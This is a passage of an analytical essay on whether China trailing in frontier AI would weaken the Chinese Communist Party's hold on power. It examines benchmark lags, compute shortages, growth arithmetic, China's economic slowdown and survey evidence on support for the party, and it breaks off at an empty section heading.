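# Would trailing in frontier AI weaken the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power at home?

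## The claim and the steps it depends on

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949 and allows no rival to compete for national power. It treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a national priority. The United States wants to stay ahead in AI. Since 2022 it has relied mainly on export controls, which are limits that it and some allies place on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. China's lag is the time its best models take to match a capability of the leading American models.

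Most arguments for prolonging China's lag in frontier AI concern military power or AI safety. Some strategists add a domestic political argument. They reason that if China stays behind in AI, its economy will grow more slowly, the party will deliver less prosperity and lose public support, and its hold on power will weaken.

### Multiplying the links

The claim depends on three causal steps: trailing in frontier AI slows China's economic growth, slower growth reduces support for the party, and reduced support weakens the party's hold on power. The conclusion follows only if all three steps hold, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps hold.

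Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that a lag slows Chinese growth noticeably, a 50% chance that such a slowdown lowers support for the party, and a 20% chance that lower support weakens its rule. The chance that all three happen is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 6%. Certainty that a lag slows growth would raise the total only to 10%, while doubling the chance that lower support weakens the party's rule would raise it to 12%. Evidence about the least likely step is therefore the most useful, because that step's probability has the most room to rise.

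The product covers only this route. A lag might hurt the party in other ways, such as through a military defeat, or help it by giving it a foreign adversary to blame. The product also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If a lag slows China's growth only slightly, and support for the party responds only weakly to growth, all three links can be real and the effect on the party's rule still too small to detect.

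### What the party's claim to rule rests on

Legitimacy is people's belief that their government has the right to rule. People may obey out of fear or habit without believing this. Performance legitimacy rests on results, such as rising incomes, order and public services, rather than on elections or ideology.

The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, who has applied the idea to both imperial and modern China, distinguishes three ways in which a state can justify its power. Under legal-electoral legitimacy, leaders accept binding laws and win elections. Ideological legitimacy comes from values that the population shares and the state claims to serve. Performance legitimacy covers economic results, the moral conduct of rulers and the defence of the territory. Real governments mix all three. The party cannot claim electoral legitimacy, and belief in communism weakened after Mao Zedong's death in 1976,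 so it relies heavily on performance. Zhao considers this an unstable foundation because it depends on concrete promises, and people can see when a government breaks them.

Writers on China usually name two other sources of legitimacy, nationalism and order, which this scheme does not list separately. Keeping order is a result, so it counts as performance. Nationalism is partly performance, as when the party defends territory, but the story of a great nation recovering its rightful place works more like an ideology. Performance legitimacy is therefore much broader than growth, and a party that delivers less growth may still deliver safe streets and a defiant foreign policy. For the strategists' argument to hold, the party must rely on performance, and growth must also count for more than the other kinds of performance or at least be hard to replace with them.

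### Zeng's three gambles

The closest scholarly statement of the claim is *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* (Zeng 2020), published in *International Affairs*. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argues there that surveillance alone cannot guarantee the party's survival, however powerful it becomes. Survival depends on how AI affects the party's main sources of legitimacy: economic growth, social stability and ideology. In Zeng's account, Beijing is gambling on success in all three.

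The claim depends first on economic growth. Zeng calls economic performance the primary source of the party's legitimacy since the early 1980s, and reads China's AI plans as a response to a slowing economy. If the AI industry booms and living standards rise, the party benefits. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for an AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030.

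AI strengthens the security services, which helps keep the country stable, but it also threatens jobs, and Zeng expects China's rush into AI to make that disruption worse. This weakens the strategists' argument, because a lag that slowed adoption would spare the party some of the upheaval.

The ideological gamble is the most speculative of the three. Since the 1980s, the party's socialist commitments have conflicted with the quasi-capitalist policies that made China richer. Zeng says planned economies failed because workers had little reason to work hard and planners could not process information as fast as markets do. Very advanced AI might solve both problems, with machines doing the work and computers doing the planning, and so vindicate the party's founding doctrine. Zeng places this in the remote future and thinks that, for now, simply discussing the idea has propaganda value.

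Zeng's article supports the strategists' claim less than it first appears to. Zeng's test for growth is whether China builds a booming AI economy, which a country can do while trailing the leader. Zeng also notes that the contest with the United States is often irrelevant to the firms and local governments that carry out the plans. Only the ideological gamble requires a comparison, because a system can prove superior only to another system. The article offers a framework but no measurements, and it does not estimate how far support would fall if a gamble failed. It also predates today's models and deals mostly with narrow systems such as facial recognition. It repeats the investor Kai-Fu Lee's view that data matters more than computing power, which is harder to defend now that chips are China's tightest constraint.

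### Approval, policy and power

"Weakening the party" can mean at least three things. Public approval of the government may drop. The government may change course under pressure, for example by spending more on pensions or dropping an unpopular rule. Or the party may lose its monopoly on political power. Regime stability is the likelihood that the party keeps this monopoly, regardless of its popularity, so it concerns only the third outcome.

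Evidence for one of these outcomes is often weak evidence for the next, and sometimes it is evidence against it. For example, by Zeng's account, the party had lost its last source of popular support after Mao and faced a broken economy, and it saved itself by abandoning central planning for market reforms. Changing policy under pressure may therefore help a government last longer. A strategist who would be content with a more cautious or more distracted Beijing has a much easier claim to support than one who expects the party to fall, and the two claims need different evidence.

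### The opposing view

Others think the party can safely trail the frontier. They argue that its surveillance and censorship do not need the best models, and that a strong domestic AI industry can supply growth and national pride without leading the world. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier leaders with a changing group of dozens of capable Chinese developers. Wu (2026), in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, argues that China is competing with models cheap enough and good enough for mass adoption, and that whether the American ones are better may not matter. Both pieces are commentary, and neither is about the party's security. But if Wu is right, the first step in the strategists' argument fails, because growth would depend on spreading adequate AI widely and the lag would hardly affect it.

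### How far behind China is

People discussing this claim tend to conflate how capable a country's models are, how much computing power it has, and how widely its people and firms use AI. China's position differs on each.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and on that index every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data through December 2025.

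In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of front-end coding tests, and notes that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* repeats his argument, but its headline puts the gap at a couple of weeks.

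Epoch AI's index gives a less dramatic picture, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. The Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, reproduces these scores in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. At that pace, the five-point gap amounts to a little over four months. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* adds that the model's preliminary score fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so Kimi K3 was what one would have expected from China by July.

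Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. These comparisons between open and closed models are only a rough stand-in for China against the United States, though the leading open models are now Chinese.

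Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap in test scores instead of time. It reported a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, after DeepSeek's September release, the figure was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. These percentages are a poor guide to time because, when most models score near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can represent many months of work.

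The lag also varies by skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved writing exploits for real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on 20 tasks on average.

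The evidence suggests that Chinese models trailed the frontier by three to eight months in general capability in the second half of 2026, and by more on some of the hardest tasks. New releases shift this estimate. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), 16 points above Kimi K3. The real gap is probably smaller, because Chinese companies have released newer models since July.

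Some signs also suggest that the lag may soon grow. Chinese developers have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), shows increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to offset the chip limits. American companies have since tightened their defences against distillation, and on November 19 a new US rule restricted Chinese firms' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who told Reuters that the developer Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to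 a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes capabilities that China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States. American policy partly determines how far China lags, so today's figure may not hold under tighter controls or a deliberate effort to widen the lead, of the kind Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have advocated.

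The gap in computing power is far larger. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. These figures count chips by location, so they understate what Chinese companies can use, because those companies also rent chips abroad. Smuggling adds more. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data that suggest $3 billion of chips entered China illicitly through Malaysia. China also doesn't get full value from the chips it has. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often run on different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each.

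Use is the hardest of the three to compare. Chinese models are popular with developers. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model over 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. The ranking is little evidence of how much AI is used in Chinese factories, hospitals and government offices, where the state is pushing adoption through its AI Plus programme. Most of the economic gain from a technology comes from its spread into everyday use, called diffusion, rather than from its invention. A lag in models slows Chinese growth only to the extent that it limits what those factories and offices can do. A shortage of chips might limit them more, because running a model for hundreds of millions of people takes computing power long after training ends.

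## How much growth a lag would cost China

A country that receives every improvement in AI nine months late has a somewhat smaller economy than it otherwise would, but its economy grows at the same pace. Economists call this one-time shortfall in output a level effect, and a shortfall that grows every year a growth-rate effect. The strategists expect the party to deliver less and less prosperity over time. Their prediction depends on a growth-rate effect, which a lag produces mainly if it keeps getting longer.

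### A steady lag and a widening lag

Suppose AI adds *g* percentage points a year to productivity in the leading country, and China reaches each stage *L* years later. After *t* years, AI has raised the leader's output by roughly *g* × *t* per cent and China's by *g* × (*t* − *L*) per cent. The gap between them is *g* × *L*, which doesn't depend on *t*, so it doesn't grow over time if the lag is steady.

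China's growth from AI is the rate at which *g* × (*t* − *L*) rises. If the lag *L* is steady, that rate is *g*, the same as the leader's. If the lag changes, the rate is *g* × (1 − d*L*/d*t*), where d*L*/d*t* is how many years the lag lengthens each year.

If *g* is 1.5 points and China lags by nine months, its output is about 1.1% (1.5 × 0.75) lower than it would be at the frontier. An economy growing at 4.5% a year grows by that much in three months. The nine-month lag assumed here is slightly longer than the three to eight months that the evidence supports for late 2026.

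If the lag lengthens by three months every year, China's annual growth from AI falls from 1.5 points to 1.5 × 0.75, a loss of about 0.4 points. After ten years the lag is more than three years and output is nearly 5% lower than it would be with no lag. If the lag shrinks, China grows faster than the United States while it catches up.

This derivation holds *g*, AI's contribution to growth, constant. If *g* rises every year, even a steady lag costs some growth, because China always gets the smaller gains of an earlier period. For example, if *g* rises by 0.2 points each year, a nine-month lag costs 0.15 points of growth. That is still modest, but the cost would be large if growth abroad became explosive.

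The *L* in the derivation is also a delay in putting AI to productive use, which could differ by years from the delay in building models that benchmarks measure.

### What AI adds to growth

A *g* of 1.5 points is high by the standards of the economic literature. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists from the OECD and Harvard, estimates that the computer and internet boom added 1 to 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005. In its central scenario, AI adds only 0.1 to 0.95 points a year to the growth of real income per person over the next decade, depending on the country, with the United States near the top of the range.

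Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate in *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) that after ten years AI raises output by 3.5% in China and 5.4% in the United States in an optimistic case, and by 1.2% and 1.8% in a cautious one. China's gain averages between 0.1 and 0.35 percentage points a year.

Cerutti and colleagues begin with an assumed productivity gain and scale it for each country by three factors: how many workers hold jobs that AI can affect, how ready the country's institutions and infrastructure are, and how freely it can obtain AI technology. China does well on readiness but gains less than the United States because a smaller share of its workers hold jobs that AI can affect. In the part of the economy that doesn't trade abroad, mostly services, 43% of Chinese workers hold jobs highly exposed to AI, against 67% of American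 workers. The calculation assumes China has full access to AI technology, so none of the difference comes from weaker models or scarcer chips.

The gap between their two cases reflects a dispute among economists about how much work AI will profitably take over. For the United States, Daron Acemoglu assumes about 5% of tasks and estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume about 30% and get a median estimate of 0.7 points.

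The table applies the derivation to this range of values.

| Assumed yearly gain from AI (*g*) | Output lost to a steady nine-month lag | Yearly growth lost if the lag widens by three months a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 points (Cerutti and colleagues, China, cautious) | 0.1% | 0.03 points |
| 0.34 points (Cerutti and colleagues, China, optimistic) | 0.3% | 0.09 points |
| 0.95 points (Filippucci and colleagues, highest country) | 0.7% | 0.24 points |
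| 1.5 points (illustration) | 1.1% | 0.38 points |

The published estimates are probably too low. Filippucci and colleagues' baseline counts a task as exposed only if the language models of 2023 could speed it up considerably, and models have improved greatly since then. Cerutti and colleagues warn that their method, which counts exposed workers, may miss gains from smarter robots and machines. That omission matters more for China than for most countries. For these reasons, this section uses a *g* of 1.5 points, more than four times the IMF economists' optimistic figure for China.

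In their model, the most China could lose by getting no benefit from AI is the whole 3.5% over ten years, or about a third of a point of growth a year. They model restricted access, with export limits in mind, by halving the productivity gains of emerging and low-income countries, but they exempt China, the main target of the actual controls. Applying the same halving to China would lower its growth by roughly 0.17 points a year.

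Some larger and more immediate figures measure spending on AI rather than productivity. Yicai's opinion article *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth* (2026) puts AI's contribution to Chinese growth at 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points in 2025 and 2026, counting investment, supply chains and exports of AI-related goods. Estevao's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that AI investment accounts for a large share of recent growth in the United States. Building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction, whether or not anyone later uses it productively.

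Part of what Americans spend on AI goes to China. An economist quoted in Axios' *The global stakes of China's slowdown* (2026) said Chinese exports were still benefiting from the global AI boom. A faster American AI build-out can therefore raise Chinese growth in the short run.

### Spreading AI through the economy

Filippucci and colleagues calculate each sector's gain by multiplying the saving AI makes on a typical task by the share of tasks it can help with and by the rise in the share of firms that use it. Weaker models reduce the saving per task, and perhaps the number of suitable tasks. Adoption is a separate factor, so a country can make up for weaker models if more of its firms use AI.

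Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading country's models save 30% on each suitable task, half of all tasks are suitable, and the share of firms using AI rises by 30 percentage points. Productivity then rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 4.5%. If a trailing country's models save only 27% but its share of firms using AI rises by 40 points, its productivity rises by 5.4%.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known historical case that diffusion matters more than invention. He argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late 19th century less by inventing the key technologies than by training enough ordinary engineers to spread machine methods across many industries. Similarly, during the computer boom, Europe could buy the same computers as America but gained much less, which Filippucci and colleagues attribute to slower adoption, notably in services such as retail.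 When they vary the pace at which AI spreads, the average gain rises by about 50% if it spreads as mobile phones did and falls by about 40% if it spreads as slowly as electricity. A few months' difference in model quality is unlikely to have as large an effect.

Whether this favours China is less clear. Huang Ping, a public policy scholar in Shenzhen, believes it does. In an essay translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang concedes that China is weak at original breakthroughs, or going "from 0 to 1", but thinks it excels at scaling technologies up, or going "from 1 to 10", as it did with high-speed rail, mobile payments and electric vehicles. Huang recommends that China aim for rough parity with the United States while the state creates demand for AI through its own purchasing. Ding has argued nearly the opposite, that China is better at producing new technology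 than at spreading it, and points to Chinese firms' slow uptake of cloud computing and industrial software. Ding's evidence is more relevant here, because productivity gains from AI depend more on how ordinary firms use it, while Huang's examples are mostly consumer products and state-built infrastructure.

Beijing has made AI diffusion official policy. AI Plus, the programme that the State Council set out in August 2025, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It calls for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The current Five-Year Plan repeats the aim. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on wide deployment of models that are good enough.

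The uptake targets are a weak guide to growth, since a phone that comes with an AI assistant raises uptake without making anyone more productive. The programme could also disappoint, according to *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* by Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Venture capital may run short while local governments have little cash, those governments may waste money duplicating one another's projects, and the technology may hit unexpected bottlenecks. Singer also thinks fast success could bring social disruption, including lost jobs.

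There is little evidence on how widely China has actually adopted AI. Its output of industrial robots rose 29.1% in the first nine months of 2026 and its software and information services grew 10.4%, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). These figures measure production, and many of the robots may be exported or do work that needs no recent AI. Wood Mackenzie expects the core AI industry to grow by 30% this year but calls it a small part of the economy in *China economic focus July 2026* (2026). As of May, JPMorganChase could not yet see productivity gains in macroeconomic data that would justify the sums invested in AI.

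Adopting AI late would still hurt China's economy. Filippucci and colleagues simulate a country that adopts no AI while every other country does. It benefits from cheaper imports, but its exporters struggle to compete with more productive rivals, so its income may barely rise. The loss is greatest for exporters of finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services. China mostly exports manufactured goods, which gives it some protection.

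### Chips for running models

The diffusion argument assumes that China can run its models as widely as it wants. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), the economists Di Guo and Chenggang Xu put the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, and say the gap is widening. Other estimates of China's share are somewhat lower. Guo and Xu expect the shortage of computing power to hold Chinese developers back as they seek users abroad. It could also limit how much AI is used at home.

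A rough calculation shows how a chip shortage could make China's lag in using AI longer than its lag in models. On Guo and Xu's figures, the United States has five times China's computing power. If American computing power doubles every year, China has today what the United States had about 2.3 years ago. If use depends entirely on computing power, *L* is 2.3 years instead of nine months, and with a *g* of 1.5 points China's output is about 3.5% lower. China's growth rate is unaffected as long as both countries' computing power grows at the same rate. But if China's doubles only every 15 months while America's still doubles every year, the lag in use lengthens by more than two months a year, and China's annual growth is 0.3 points lower.

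This is the most plausible way for export controls to slow Chinese growth, and it could happen even if Chinese models keep pace on every benchmark. But the calculation probably overstates the effect. American data centres serve customers worldwide, so China doesn't need to match their number to serve its own economy. Chinese developers have also made their models need less computing power to run, which gets more use out of each chip. And many jobs in factories and offices don't need the largest models.

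Domestic chips help less than some Chinese accounts suggest. According to Huang's essay, Huawei's Ascend 910B runs models with about 90% of the performance of the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020.

There seems to be no published estimate of how much AI use Chinese firms forgo because they lack chips. Such an estimate would help settle the question more than another benchmark comparison would. If queues and high prices were keeping ordinary firms from using AI, the first step in the strategists' argument, that a lag would cost China growth, would look considerably stronger.

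### The slowdown China already has

China's growth is weakening for reasons that have little to do with AI. Official GDP growth was 5.0% in the first quarter of 2026, 4.3% in the second and 4.5% in the third. The nine-month figure of 4.6% is within the government's target of 4.5 to 5%.

Property is the largest problem. The state news portal 中国网's *中国发布丨国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026) reports that investment in property development fell 20.6% in the first nine months of the year. Total fixed investment fell 7.2%, or 4.2% excluding property. The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2026) links weak demand throughout the economy to the long property slump and the damage it has done to local governments' finances.

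Households are not making up the difference. Retail sales of consumer goods rose only 1.1% over the nine months, though spending on services rose 5%. According to Yicai's *Q2 GDP* (2026), consumption contributed 1.9 percentage points to growth in the second quarter, down from 2.3 in the first. That one-quarter drop of 0.4 points is as large as the amount a widening lag would take off annual growth under the generous assumption about AI.

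Exports grew 16.4% in the first nine months, and *China's economy in Q2* (2026), from the Berlin think tank MERICS, calls them crucial to an otherwise flagging economy. Debt passed 300% of GDP last year, double its 2008 level, and each extra yuan of borrowing now produces less growth than it used to, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress.

Deflation has eased, at least in the official data. In 2025 prices were still falling across the economy, and growth before adjusting for inflation was the lowest since 1976, as the Warsaw think tank OSW (2026) noted. By September 2026 consumer prices were 0.9% higher than a year earlier and factory-gate prices 5.0% higher. Factories' input costs had risen 6.9%, while consumer prices excluding food and energy were up only 1.0%. Rising costs therefore look like a more likely cause of the price increases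 than a recovery in household demand.

Ageing will matter more in the long run. In February the IMF (2026) projected that growth would slow from 5.0% in 2025 to 3.7% in 2029. Its staff report attributes the slowdown to a shrinking labour force, falling returns on investment and slower productivity growth. In July the fund raised its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 by 0.2 and 0.1 points, which does little to change the path. AI could offset some of the decline in the workforce, so the effects of a lag and of ageing partly overlap. But the projected slowdown of 1.3 points is more than three times the 0.4 points a year that the widening lag costs in the generous case, and about 15 times the figure implied by the IMF economists' optimistic estimate.

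All of these comparisons rely on official growth figures, which many economists doubt. The best-known sceptics, at the New York research firm Rhodium Group, estimate that China grew by 2.5 to 3.0% in 2025, roughly half the official rate, and forecast growth of 1.0 to 2.5% for 2026 (Rosen, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *China's Economy*). They disagree with Beijing most about investment. According to official statistics, investment added 0.9 points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, but Rhodium believes it subtracted between 0.7 and 1.2 points over the full year. They also point out that no economy on record has grown by 5% a year through years of persistent deflation. The 2026 forecast may prove too low because it dates from December 2025, before prices turned up and exports surged.

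The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, takes a middle position, putting 2025 growth about one percentage point below the official 5.0%, according to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives*. For the second quarter of 2026, BOFIT's *China's GDP growth slows in second quarter* (2026) puts growth at 3.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 4.7%. Econbrowser's *Catching up with the news overseas, China downside surprise* (2026) finds signs of slower growth than reported but advises waiting for a more systematic assessment before declaring a catastrophic decline.

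Beijing may not know the true growth rate either. Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025) argues that China's leaders do not keep a second, honest set of accounts. They stick to a growth figure of about 5% because it supports the party's legitimacy, attracts investors and gives local officials a target.

Estimates of China's growth in 2025 differ by two percentage points or more. If a lag in AI cut growth by 0.1 or even 0.4 points a year, the loss would be very hard to detect in the statistics, and ordinary households would find it even harder to tell apart from the effects of falling house prices.

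### Whether party rule holds back innovation

Guo and Xu think the party itself is a deeper cause of the lag than American policy. They argue that no industrial revolution has ever begun outside advanced democratic capitalism, and that such revolutions need secure property rights, enforceable contracts and a long series of innovations that build on each other. The party controls the courts, banks and universities and can direct private firms, so it can concentrate resources on a single success such as DeepSeek, as the Soviet Union did with the Sputnik satellite. But Guo and Xu doubt that it can sustain a long series of innovations.

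They add an argument about demand. High American wages give firms a reason to automate, and rich customers buy what the new technology produces. In China the state controls resources that would otherwise reach households, which keeps incomes and spending down. AI lets an economy produce more, but that does not fix a shortage of buyers. The Tokyo Foundation's *China's Economy at the Crossroads* (2025) offers a similar diagnosis without the emphasis on AI, attributing China's declining efficiency to heavy state ownership and top-down control. It finds no sign of change in the new Five-Year Plan.

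Political scientist Jennifer Lind disagrees about innovation. In Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), she starts from Samuel Huntington's "king's dilemma", in which a ruler who keeps tight control stifles growth, while one who loosens it risks being overthrown. Lind argues that China's leaders largely escaped this dilemma through "smart authoritarianism", which combines firm political control with selective openness. They invested in education, let scientists and businesspeople travel, welcomed foreign investment and tolerated a large private sector under supervision. They also replaced some open violence with subtler censorship and pre-emptive pressure. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, overtaking France, Germany and Japan.

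Guo and Xu's historical claim is the weakest part of their case. There have been only a few industrial revolutions, and not all the countries that led them were democracies. Most British adults could not vote when steam power spread, and imperial Germany led the world in chemicals. Their claim is also about leading a revolution, and China could grow a great deal without leading one. South Korea and Taiwan grew fast under authoritarian governments by adopting technologies invented elsewhere.

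Lind's evidence of patents, rankings and successful exporters shows that China can innovate, but Lind acknowledges the critics' complaint that innovation has yet to raise productivity. Some of the openness Lind describes is also shrinking. After the founders of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, moved to Singapore and Meta bought the company, Beijing barred the founders from leaving China and ordered the companies to undo the sale, according to JPMorganChase. These measures suggest that the government has not fully escaped the king's dilemma.

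On balance, Lind is more persuasive than Guo and Xu about whether China can produce advanced technology, and the AI models of 2026 support Lind's view. Guo and Xu better explain why that technology brings Chinese households so little, an explanation supported by the weak consumption figures.

Much like the strategists, Guo and Xu write that the Soviet bloc's failure to keep up with the West in the last industrial revolution eventually contributed to the collapse of its communist regimes. But the Soviet bloc fell behind in a whole technological era, whereas China trails by months in one technology and leads in several others. Lind notes that the Soviet economy was never half the size of America's, while China's is already as large by some measures.

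If Guo and Xu are right about demand, their argument also weakens the case for prolonging the lag. An economy that cannot turn AI into growth has a small *g*, so it loses little by getting AI late. Export controls would then withhold something the party's own policies already prevent China from using well.

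## Whether slower growth lowers support for the party

Even in the generous case, a widening lag in AI would take only about 0.4 percentage points a year off China's growth. China has already been through a much larger slowdown, with official growth falling from above 10% in 2010 to 5.0% in 2025. If support for the party depended closely on growth, that slowdown should have badly damaged support, so the past 15 years are the best available test of the second step in the strategists' argument. The test relies on opinion surveys, and people in China have reasons not to tell a stranger what they think of the party.

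### Why surveys overstate support

Researchers who ask Chinese people directly nearly always find overwhelming approval of the government. In the 2018 wave of the World Values Survey, an international poll, 94.6% of Chinese respondents reported a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government. Truex (2025) reviews decades of this research in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China, and Why It Matters* and calls what it measures expressed support, the approval people state when asked. People may privately approve less than they say.

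Fear is the obvious reason for respondents to exaggerate their support. Truex has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer, but respondents live under close surveillance and don't know who will read their answers. Some also treat a survey as an exam. Chinese schools test students on party doctrine, and the scholar Yasheng Huang, who has run many surveys in China, warns that respondents sometimes try to guess the "standard" answer. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) found that people who generally adjust their behaviour to impress others exaggerate their trust in the central government more than people who don't.

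Other respondents decline to answer. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Xiaoxiao Shen and Truex, 2020) compares how often people say "don't know" to questions about the regime and to harmless political questions. By this measure, about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable giving their views of the regime. These people are more often older, rural or less educated. False answers seem to follow a different pattern. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found them most common among wealthy, urban and younger people, who may find it harder to claim plausibly that they have no opinion and so feel obliged to give the approved one.

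Shen and Truex mention experiments that showed no sign of fear. People's answers were no more politically correct after researchers told them that the party was connected with the survey. But this result is ambiguous, since respondents may assume that the party can see any survey.

The samples have also become worse. In the 2000s, Western and Chinese universities jointly ran large face-to-face surveys and used GPS to reach migrants and remote households. Such collaborations are now harder to arrange, and many researchers pay volunteers on internet panels instead. Panel members tend to be young, urban and educated, and they are more likely than the general population to belong to the party. Some rush through surveys for the money, and some are bots. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but not to groups that are missing altogether. Truex has never seen a survey that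 adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs.

### List experiments

A list experiment lets people reveal a sensitive opinion without stating it. Researchers randomly divide the sample into two groups. People in one group see a list of harmless items and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the other group do the same with a list that also includes the sensitive item. Because the groups are random, the harmless items should produce the same average count in both, so the sensitive item accounts for any difference.

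Nicholson and Huang asked one group how many of the following they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. A second group saw the same list with the central government added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first group trusts 2.1 items on average and the second trusts 2.8. The difference of 0.7 means that about 70% of people trust the central government. If 92% say they trust it when asked directly, direct questioning overstates trust by 22 points.

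The method does not protect people who trust everything on the list or nothing on it, because their count reveals their answer. Including drug users on the list helps, since few people trust them. The estimates are also imprecise. With 500 people in each group and counts that typically vary by 0.8 around the average, the 70% in the example has a margin of error of about ten points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about two points.

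The best-known results come from two online studies that Truex discusses. Carter, Carter and Schick found that about 95% of respondents supported Xi Jinping, the party's leader, when asked directly, but only 65 to 70% did in a list experiment. In their published paper, Robinson and Tannenberg estimated that 24.5 to 26.5% of respondents censored themselves, up from 16 to 22 points in their working paper. Li, Shi and Zhu found a gap of 28 points. Other studies found much smaller gaps. Wenfang Tang put a list experiment into the World Values Survey of 2012–13 and found a gap of only four points.

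| Study | Sample | Support in the list experiment | Gap from direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Face to face, national | 88% (central government) | 4 points |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online | 77% (central government) | 14 points |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online | 67% (local government) | 5 points |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Online | 65–70% (Xi Jinping) | 25–30 points |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online | 66% (central government) | about 25 points |
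| Li, Shi and Zhu | Online | 62% (national leaders) | 28 points |

In *Support for government in China*, Hickel collects most of these estimates and argues that support is genuine. All of them are above half, but the margins of error are wide. Nicholson and Huang's 95% confidence interval for trust in the central government runs from 56% to 97%. That range includes the 90% who said they trusted it when asked directly, so the study can't rule out that people were telling the truth. Tang had the best sample, but an interviewer was present, and the survey took place at the very start of Xi's rule. Truex concludes that surveys almost certainly inflate support for the party, that real support is still broad, and that nobody has yet combined a sound technique with a good national sample.

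People can trust the government without approving of everything it does. In 2018, just after China abolished the term limit on its presidency, Nicholson and Huang found that about 60% of those who took a side supported the change when asked directly, compared with 37% in the list experiment.

Changes in support matter more than its level for testing the effect of slower growth. If people always exaggerated their support by 25 points, a real fall would still show up in direct answers. But people may exaggerate more as a government becomes more repressive, and then expressed support can stay flat while real support declines. Nicholson and Huang see tentative signs of this, since real trust in the central government may have fallen somewhat between Tang's survey and theirs while direct answers barely changed. However, the two surveys used different methods, so the comparison is weak.

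### Satisfaction during the first years of the slowdown

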